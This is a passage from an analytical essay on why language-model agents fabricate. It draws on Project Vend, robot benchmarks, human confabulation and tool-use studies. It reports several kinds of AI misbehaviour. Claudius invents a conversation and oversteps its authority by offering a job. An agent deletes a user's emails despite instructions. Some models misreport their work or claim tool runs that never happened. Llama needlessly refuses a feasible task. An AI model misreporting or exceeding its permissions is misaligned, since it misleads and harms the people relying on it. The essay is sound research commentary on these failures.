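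Claudius made two mistakes here. It accepted someone else's account of the votes instead of collecting a ballot from each voter. It also treated a vote about a name as the election of a person. The second mistake was a fabrication, since nobody had held such an election, and Claudius could have prevented it by asking the organisers what the vote was for.

The second failure began when an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked that employee to become its security officer and opened pay negotiations at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage. Claudius lacked information about its own role and should have asked the people in charge whether it could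 hire staff. The low offer was an error rather than a fabrication, and Claudius could have avoided it by looking up the minimum wage, which is public information.

In the third case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle any difference from the agreed price. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. A legal search before agreeing would have been enough to catch the problem. Knowing the engineer better would not have helped, because the agents were missing general knowledge that was available in print. Seymour's approval offered little protection because, as Anthropic notes, both agents used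 the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

Only the first of these cases includes a clear fabrication, and only the first two depended on knowledge of particular people and roles. The cases are therefore better evidence that agents act without checking than that they invent things because they lack social grounding.

### Whether training to be helpful explains the failures

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. In all three failures, the agents went along with an employee's proposal or report. Seymour's job was to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The preference training that Shaikh and colleagues studied is a possible mechanism, since it rewards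 answering a request immediately over asking about it first.

This explanation doesn't fit the Sarah episode well. Claudius wasn't satisfying anyone's request when it invented the conversation, and an agent too eager to please would have accepted the correction instead of threatening to change supplier. Anthropic compares this sudden suspicion with findings that its models can be "too righteous and over-eager", which is almost the opposite of being too nice.

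Defenders of the helpfulness explanation could reply that the episode involved an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that one cause needn't explain every failure. They could also say that training makes a model obliging towards the people it serves, and Claudius was dealing with a supplier. Similarly, an agent in Vending-Bench threatened a supplier with legal action every day. But role-play would produce the same pattern, since human shopkeepers are often polite to customers and stern with suppliers.

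Claudius believed a false claim about the vote and rejected a true one about Sarah. In both cases it could have asked someone in a position to know, but it didn't. Its training to be helpful may partly explain why.

The experimenters could learn more by varying who corrects Claudius. If it backed down when a customer told it that Sarah didn't exist, but argued when the supplier said so, its training to please customers would be a likely reason, though role-play could also explain the difference. If it argued with both, that training would explain little about how it defends its inventions.

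## How embodied agents meet the unfamiliar, and what happens when a language model controls a body

According to the argument's fifth premise, the world would have corrected an embodied agent in Claudius's position. The premise depends on the feedback loop between acting and sensing, which bodies usually have. But people with healthy senses also invent things, and robots can act as though a missing object were still there.

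### A cup that is no longer there

Suppose a robot has to carry a 300-gram cup across a room, and someone takes the cup away just before the gripper reaches it.

1. The control program sends the gripper to the place where the camera last saw the cup.
2. The fingers close. A cup would stop them partway, but they close completely.
3. The arm rises. A force sensor in the wrist should register about 3 newtons, the weight of the cup, but it reads zero.
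4. The program compares the two figures and finds a difference of 3 newtons.
5. It cancels the delivery and searches the table again with the camera.

A language-model agent with the same job can write "picked up the cup" without having done so. That sentence becomes part of its input, and the most likely next sentence is about carrying the cup somewhere. Only a message from a tool or a person can contradict the claim.

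The robot and the language-model agent differ less than they seem to. The robot recovers only because its program compares the sensor reading with the expected result. If an engineer left out that check (step 4), the robot would cross the room with an empty gripper. And if the language-model agent's gripper tool returned "force: 0 newtons", the agent would have the same evidence as the robot.

Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on sensing as much as possible. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. Herbert, a robot from his MIT laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its fingers closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between them, and its arm withdrew once they had closed. The program did not record any plan to pick up a can, so if a person put one in Herbert's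 hand, the robot carried it off just the same.

Herbert made no reports, so it could not falsely report picking up a can. It also could not tell anyone where it had found a can the day before. An agent that has to answer such questions needs a memory, and it often can't check that memory by looking at the world as it is now.

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues make a broader case for action in *Generating meaning* (2024). They draw on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register. In a simplified form, the error is

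ε = o − g(μ)

where μ is what the agent believes, g(μ) is the sensation it should then have, and o is the sensation it does have. For the robot, μ is "the cup is in the gripper", g(μ) is 3 newtons and o is zero. The agent can reduce the error by changing its belief, or by acting until the sensation matches, for instance by finding the cup and lifting it. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that living things constantly test their models this way because they have to control the effects of their actions. Generative AI learns its models passively, and they think it therefore lacks the basis for genuine understanding.

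Active inference also allows for an embodied agent that ignores what it senses. In this theory, the agent weights each prediction error by how reliable it considers the sense involved. If the weight is close to zero, even a large error barely changes the agent's belief.

### What a body adds, and what software can share

A robot's sensors keep supplying evidence even when the robot isn't looking for it. For example, a force sensor reads zero when the gripper is empty, even if the robot has no reason to doubt its grip. Claudius received new text only when somebody wrote to it or it used a tool, and it could make several claims in a single message before receiving any more.

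Much of an embodied agent's evidence also comes from its own actions. A robot that pushes a cup and sees it slide has learned what pushing does, something that records of other people's behaviour often leave out. Software can get this kind of evidence without a body. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by pressing keys and watching a grid change.

Mistakes can injure an animal or damage a robot. A squirrel that misjudges a gap falls, and both pain and natural selection make squirrels more careful about gaps. A robot that falls down the stairs costs its owner money, but the fall changes its behaviour only if somebody uses the accident to retrain or reprogram it. In this respect, robots are more like chatbots than like animals.

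The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026) that human brains keep making connections all day, while a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. When he gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of one of his unpublished essays, it correctly named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had recognized his writing. It had learned his style in training, and Lee argues that a model has far less capacity to learn a new writer's style afterwards.

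Developers compensate by letting agents write notes. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 reads its whole memory at the start of each simulated day. At night, the model goes through the day's transcript and adds, updates or merges memory entries. Each day contains about 130,000 tokens, based on an estimate of how many words an American reads or hears daily.

Lee compares such an agent to a job that a different temporary worker does each week, guided by the last one's notes. Notes can't easily convey knowledge that nobody knows how to put into words, and they can omit something essential. Lee mentions a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any. The software later shortened the agent's history and dropped her instruction not to delete anything, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

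### People who confabulate

Having a body is not enough to prevent confabulation, since people confabulate too. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Some patients fill the gaps in their memory with false accounts. A man who has been in hospital for weeks may say, when a doctor asks about yesterday, that he went to work and had lunch with a colleague. Such accounts often draw on real memories from another time. He can see the ward around him, but he can't tell from it where he was yesterday, and he doesn't use what he sees to question his story.

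Split-brain patients have had surgery, usually for epilepsy, that cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In an experiment from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and at the same time showed a snowy scene to the right half. He then had to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left hand, which the right half controls. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

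Both choices were sensible, and his eyes and hands worked. But the half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow, so he made up a reason that fitted the information it did have. Nothing he could see or feel contradicted the reason, and he gave it without any sign of doubt. Transluce found o3 in a similar position when users asked how it had reached an answer and it no longer had access to its earlier reasoning.

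These patients show that people with working bodies can still fluently invent explanations when the system that produces the explanation can't access the relevant facts or doesn't check against them. Because the patients have brain injuries or have had surgery, they don't show how often healthy people confabulate. A body gives good evidence about what is in front of it, but Claudius's claim about Sarah concerned a past conversation. Having a body would not have shown a human shopkeeper that the same memory was false. He would have needed to check his messages or believe the person who corrected him.

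### Plans for objects that are not in the room

Some household robots use a language model to plan actions that another program carries out. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this planning step by giving twelve models a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated room. Each model had to state the goals in a formal notation, for example that the soap should be inside the washing machine.

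The researchers created mismatches between the task and the room in four ways. They mentioned an irrelevant object that wasn't there, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer." They removed an object the task required. They renamed objects in the room, so that a bucket became a pail. They replaced the room's contents with those of an unrelated room, so that nothing the task required was present. The table shows the percentage of objects in each model's plans that did not exist in the room, for the harder of two simulated environments.

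| Model | No mismatch | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The figures for renamed objects overstate the problem, because a model that wrote "bucket" for an object listed as "pail" had not invented anything. In the unrelated room, the right response was to produce no plan, but most models produced one anyway. Reasoning before answering did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose figure for that room fell from 36.0 to 18.4 per cent with reasoning switched off.

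A plan without fabrications could still be bad. One model, told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, turned on the shower instead. Another correctly reported that there was no cat to pick up, then changed the goal to picking up some clothes.

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three of the smaller models feedback on their plans for the unrelated room. They asked about particular absent objects and counted how often the plans mentioned them. Before the feedback, the plans mentioned 66 to 71 per cent of these objects. General advice reduced this to between 55 and 61 per cent. When the feedback named the objects that didn't exist, the figure fell to between 25 and 42 per cent, so the models still often included an object in their plans after reading that it was absent.

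No robot carried out these plans, so the experiment can't show whether a body would have helped. A robot sent to use the washing machine would have found none. Whether it recovered would depend on what it reported to the language model, and on whether the model then ended the task or turned on the shower instead.

### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, which had run the shop with Anthropic, put language models in charge of a real robot a few months later. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and exchange messages with people on Slack. The robot had no arms, so the test required little fine motor control. Its job was to deliver butter to someone in an office, and the researchers also tested parts of the job separately.

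Each model tried each task five times. Three people also operated the robot through a web page, using the same commands as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
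| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 95 |

The task with the absent user is closest to the fifth premise. The map showed where the user should be, and the camera could show that nobody was there. The robot only had to notice this and ask, but none of the six models tested did so in any run. Grok 4 also failed to wait for confirmation in one delivery. It wrote "Butter delivered at your location!" and set off for its charger six seconds later.

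The people succeeded using the same camera and commands, so the robot's limited senses can't explain the models' failures. A defender of the fifth premise could fairly reply that the people had spent their whole lives in bodies and knew from experience what an empty chair means, but that would make the benefit of a body come from years of earlier learning, not from having one during the task. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about physical settings, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by its speed, Google may have built it on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is useless.

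The models also misjudged what kind of body they had. Some tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick underestimated the robot and refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained how the robot could do the job.

Some failures involved neither fabrication nor bad judgement. When asked to find the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held it and turned to get a better view, but lost its bearings. It wrote "I'm lost!" and went back to its base. This was scored as a failure, but Sharrock and colleagues note that giving no answer is often better than an overconfident one.

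These models all date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but they still have difficulty controlling a body. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to make a simulated human figure find a couch, walk up to it and sit down. The model wrote and ran code 70 times over about sixteen minutes, then stopped well before its time ran out, without completing the task. It quickly completed two tasks in other simulated worlds, including one in which it had to turn on a lamp while holding an object. These are single runs, so they don't show how often the model succeeds or fails.

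### Arms that repeat a familiar movement

Many robot arms now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models don't output text, so they can't claim to have picked up a cup, but they can still act as though a cup were there.

Researchers often test these models with LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. The models usually succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes and instructions. In one task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. It also made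 nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

Success rates fell to zero or nearly zero in many of the tests that moved objects or changed the task. π0.5 did better than the other two models. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time after the objects had moved, compared with zero for the others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised sequences of movements and did not check whether the object was there.

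Grasping at air counts as a hallucinated action because the arm's own observations contradict it. It is not a fabrication in the sense used here, because the system stated nothing. The system constantly received camera images and still made this error, which weakens the claim that contact with the world is enough to correct an agent.

Later work suggests that the arms do use their cameras, but often too late to choose the right movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69 per cent of them it followed a movement familiar from training, in 27 per cent it did what the new situation required or came close, and in 4 per cent it moved aimlessly. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and shifted the one now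 in the familiar place, the arm adjusted its path and reached accurately for the wrong object in all nine trials.

So feedback guided the movement but not the choice of target. The reason may lie in the training data, where each instruction almost always goes with one kind of movement. In the notation of information theory,

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0

where T is the task, ℓ is the instruction, and H is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the instruction is known. If it is close to zero, a model that uses the instruction to look up a memorised movement fits the training data as well as one that finds the named object in the scene. Training then gives it no reason to prefer the second method.

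In most of LIBERO, the layout of the scene identifies the task even without the instruction. This may explain an apparently conflicting result from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), which found that models still did well on LIBERO with no instruction, and tended to reach for the object from training when an instruction named another one. A model can use either the words or the picture without having to combine them.

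More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues varied the amount from a quarter of the original data to all of it, and success in tests that needed a new movement stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. They then trained the model on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction required different movements. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40 with the same number of demonstrations.

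*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that a robot may have the right information and still fail to act on it. Without further training, strengthening the model's internal signal for the target's location raised its success rate with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in language models, where a late shift towards abstaining was often too weak to prevent an unsupported answer.

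The robot arms therefore resemble Claudius more than the fifth premise suggests. Like Claudius, they followed a pattern familiar from training even though evidence against it was available. Their error is easier to notice, because anyone watching can see an arm grasp at air, whereas an invented conversation involves no visible failure.

### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT experiment that gave language-model agents simulated bodies and a long period of practice. Thirteen agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, were each placed on a separate copy of a simulated island. Each agent could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It received a text listing the position, size and shape of everything on the island, but no images. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and gave it no task.

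Each agent spent thirty hours there. Every hour, the island reset and the model's context was cleared, but the agent kept its files. One file held a log of events and another held general knowledge, in which the agent was supposed to mark what it had verified and what it only suspected. The agents built towers, bowled with a rock, laid out star patterns in blocks and ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump went higher than it had expected, and guessed that the block picked up the speed of the agent's body. It predicted that a throw during the fall would therefore go lower than a throw from the ground, tried it and was right.

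Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents and thirteen newcomers four tasks, with an hour for each. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, but only two newcomers did. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two such towers, so building a third required discovering that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. The groups did about equally well at building a single tower as tall as possible, though two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

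To find out what caused these differences, the researchers deleted particular items from three agents' files and ran each version five times on every task.

| Agent | What they deleted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | True: throwing the rock hard creates blocks | Five-block towers fell from six to two on average |
| 7 | False: blocks stack more reliably when thrown than when placed | Its tallest towers became taller |
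| 1 | True: a throw during a jump goes higher | Landing a block on the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but it got more objects up there |

Specific sentences in a text file therefore made these agents better or worse at specific tasks. This partly answers Lee's worry about frozen weights, because the notes let the agents keep useful skills from one hour to the next. But false notes also affected the agents, and even a true note could steer an agent away from a better method. The evidence comes from three agents the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often each kind of effect occurs.

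Agent 10 found and corrected one of its own false records. It had written a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten successful rounds out of ten. The agent recorded that both blocks had stayed in the air, and built a monument to the achievement. It then tried fifty rounds, and the program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It added a correction to its log, rewrote its juggling instructions and repeated the ten rounds properly in 30.7 seconds.

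The original claim was a wrong inference rather than a fabrication, since the program had reported ten successful rounds. The correction still fits the fifth premise's prediction, because a measurement of the world contradicted what the agent had written. But the measurement was a line of text, and a program without a body could have received a similar line.

This bears on whether the body or the feedback accounts for what the experienced agents learned. The newcomers had the same simulated body, model and access to the island as the experienced agents, and differed only in their files, so the body alone can't explain the difference between the groups. The experienced agents had used their bodies to gather their notes, but Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that an agent can learn hidden rules from feedback without a body. The experiment had no group that learned about the island in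 another way, such as by reading another agent's notes. If newcomers with borrowed notes did as well as the agents that wrote them, that would show that an agent doesn't need to gain the experience through its own body.

The agents also got unusually good feedback on the island. They received an accurate description of every object and a reason when an action failed, such as that the place was already occupied. But this feedback could correct only the beliefs they tested. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Agent 12 measured a tiny lift from jumping, recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time on the island's raised platforms. It never got onto one in thirty hours, although other agents climbed them repeatedly by jumping and moving at the same time.

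## Tool use: how far looking things up and checking results reduces fabrication

Agent 10 received the measurement that corrected its juggling record as a line of text, and a program without a body can get such lines from a tool. The first main counterargument builds on this. A tool's result comes from outside the model and can contradict what the model has written, so an agent that calls tools and reads the results has a feedback loop. If that loop is enough, better tools could do much of what the fifth premise credits to a body.

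### How a returned price replaces a guessed one

Suppose a customer asks a shop agent for the price of a case of imported soft drinks. The shop charges 25 per cent more than it pays.

1. The model writes a line of reasoning, which states that it needs the wholesale price. If it had to guess, it would write $18, a common price for soft drinks in its training data.
2. It writes a request that names the search tool and the drink, in the format that the scaffold recognises.
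3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context window: $31 a case, delivery in six days.
4. The model continues from text that now contains this price, and quotes $38.75.

Without the search, the agent would have quoted $22.50 and lost $8.50 on every case. Next-token prediction produces the quote either way, but only the searched price depends on what the supplier charges. If the supplier raised its price to $35, the search would return $35, while the guess would stay at $18. The search result is also an observation rather than one of the model's own actions, so the model can correctly treat it as evidence.

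The fourth step can fail. As with the robot's empty gripper, the evidence helps only if something compares it with what the agent assumed.

### What ReAct found in 2022

The cycle in this form goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They describe an agent that chooses each action from a set A, based on a context of past observations and actions:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ReAct enlarges the agent's action set A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from L is called a "thought". The agent adds the thought to its context, but this doesn't affect the environment, so it produces no observation. The agent therefore gets new evidence only by taking an action from A, however long it reasons.

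Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model, questions that required facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. The model could open an article's first five sentences, jump to the next sentence containing a given phrase, or give its answer. It also tried the questions without tools, reasoning step by step. The researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Inventions also appeared in 14 per cent of the correct attempts without tools and 6 per cent of those with them.

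The model answered slightly fewer of these questions correctly with Wikipedia (27.4 per cent) than without it (29.4 per cent). In 23 per cent of the failures with tools, the search had returned nothing useful, and in 47 per cent the reasoning went wrong, often because the agent repeated the same thought and search. On a second task, judging whether claims were true, the model did better with Wikipedia, scoring 60.9 per cent against 56.3 per cent without it.

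The best results on the second task came from searching selectively. The model judged each claim several times from memory and searched Wikipedia only if no answer came up at least half of the time. Accuracy was 64.6 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent when the model always used its most common answer from memory. Inconsistent answers were therefore a usable sign that the model needed to look something up.

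The samples are small, and the model is four years old. There is also some doubt about why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined tasks in a simulated household and found that success came mainly from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions. That finding concerns planning, so it doesn't overturn the Wikipedia results, but it suggests that the agents needed a similar example to follow when using the tools, just as they do for other tasks.

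### Rates with and without search

Newer tests agree that search reduces false statements, but they count different things. The table gives percentages.

| What the test counts | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about people and places (LongFact) | o3 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| The same | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| False claims in long answers (FActScore) | o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
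| The same | GPT-5 Thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers with at least one major error | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| Unsupported claims and faulty code (HalluHard) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

The first four rows come from two charts OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Search cut the FActScore figures by about three quarters. Changing the model had a larger effect, since GPT-5 Thinking made fewer false claims without search than its predecessor o3 did with it. GPT-5 Thinking also made fewer major errors in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows them in 22.0 per cent of o3's answers and 4.8 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's, though both could browse.

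The fifth row combines two press reports on a later system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. CCStartup (2026) gives both figures. AIgazine explains that 5.8 per cent is the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with a major error, on prompts meant to resemble real conversations. Only 0.8 per cent of its individual claims were wrong. A long answer contains many claims, so the share of answers with an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong.

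*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures because it uses deliberately hard questions and a stricter test. The questions covered law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-ups in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A second model looked up each source and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it, so even a true claim counted as a hallucination if its citation was wrong. In programming, an answer failed if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

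Search reduced fabrication most on questions about research papers and medical guidelines. Claude Opus 4.5's fabrication rate on the research questions fell from 84.0 to 29.6 per cent. In two cases the rate rose slightly with search, from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent for Opus on programming and from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking on law.

Search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research questions, Fan and colleagues measured failures to find real sources separately from failures to report them correctly.

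| Model | Search | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

One model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may therefore have a paper's real title and a short extract in its context, but still have to guess what the rest of the paper contains.

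The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with two human readers 87.9 per cent of the time about whether a source supported a claim. That is accurate enough to show a fall from 84 to 30 per cent, but not to conclude much from the two small increases.

Language models are known to be unreliable when they cite sources from memory. According to a *Nature* news report quoted by Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39 per cent of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o.

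### When the tool is missing or broken

An agent with a working search tool can look up an answer instead of guessing or abstaining. When the tool fails, the agent has to choose between those two again, and one that is used to working with tools may invent a result. In an early example, Transluce's tests found that o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether training a model to reason makes it fabricate more. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that a model could answer only with that tool. In one test the model had no tools. Asked for the current time in Park Forest Village, it might invent a clock function and the time that function supposedly returned. In the other test it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was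 to say that it didn't have the tool it needed.

Yin and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks that required tools, using the same data and rewards. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly. They also tested a newer model with its reasoning switched on and off. The table shows how often the models hallucinated, as judged by another model.

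| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The first column is closer to fabrication as defined here, because the second also includes attempts to use the irrelevant tool, which are hallucinated actions but not fabrications.

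The trained model followed instructions almost as well as before, so a general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the jump to 90.2 per cent. It had also become better at using tools when it had the right ones. Training on school mathematics, without tools, raised the rates as well. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters most.

However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. The model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final score of 0.45 compared with 0.28 for the model that called tools directly. It may have hallucinated more because it had formed a stronger habit of calling tools, whether or not its reasoning also contributed. Simply switching reasoning on in Qwen3-32B also had only a small effect.

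Prompting the model not to invent tools helped only slightly. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the hallucinations but made it noticeably less useful.

Results from larger models suggest that reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims 46.4 per cent of the time with no reasoning and 25.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. OpenAI has tested missing inputs since GPT-5, whose launch presentation included results for questions about charts with the image removed. PC Gamer reported that the presentation's graphs had bars that didn't match their numbers, so figures copied from them are unreliable.

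OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent test. The model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't admit this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both reasoned as much as they could. In programming tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol also misrepresented its work four times as often, for example by reporting checks it hadn't made. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour.

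Astra learned to reason through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's earlier reasoning models did, so this kind of training is compatible with fewer false reports. OpenAI attributes the reduction to changes throughout training, including how it grades answers, but doesn't separate their effects. Its explanation fits the analysis of scoring incentives, since penalizing made-up search results should make a model more likely to report that a search failed.

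Anthropic tests models with prompts that ask for an unavailable tool or refer to missing material. CCStartup reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 per cent on the first kind and 91.8 per cent on the second. These are almost certainly percentages of good answers, because the article treats higher scores as better and its headline refers to a "92 honesty rate", although it also calls them hallucination rates. If so, the model failed about one time in ten. Claude Mythos did worse on unavailable tools, at 84.8 per cent, and slightly better on missing material, at 93.8 per cent.

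### New tools and a required check in the shop

Project Vend's second phase tested the counterargument in the same setting as the report of Claudius and Sarah. Claudius received software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. It could now use a browser to compare suppliers' prices and delivery times, set reminders, and send customers a payment link before ordering anything.

Some changes reduced Claudius's need to decide when to look something up. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. In the first phase, Claudius had to find or remember the cost to avoid selling at a loss, and it had sold tungsten cubes for less than it paid. Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

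The change that bears most directly on fabrication was an instruction for Claudius to check a new product's price and delivery date with its research tools before quoting them. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to immediately quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, the quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts such procedures among the most effective changes it made, and compares them to checklists that remind office staff of past mistakes.

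As the phase went on, losing weeks largely disappeared. Claudius became reliable at finding goods and pricing them at a profit when customers dealt with it honestly, but it remained easy to manipulate, as the supposed election of Mihir showed.

These results can't show how much the tools contributed, because Anthropic also switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions, added the chief executive agent and opened more shops, and the staff gradually tired of haggling. To separate the effects of the model and the tools, Anthropic would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools. OpenAI's figures for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking suggest that the model mattered a good deal.

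Anthropic also did not count fabrications. Profit is a poor substitute for that count, because a shop can make money while its agents write nonsense to each other. Claudius and its chief executive sometimes exchanged such messages all night. In one exchange, they celebrated an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents, although the shops were in San Francisco, New York and London.

The rule about quotes is still informative, because Claudius already had web search in the first phase but often quoted prices without using it. The instruction to check addressed this problem, which another tool would not have done.

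### Knowing when to look

Unless a rule requires a check, the model has to recognise that it doesn't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured this with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. The hallucination rate is

H = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. It is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right, not among all questions.

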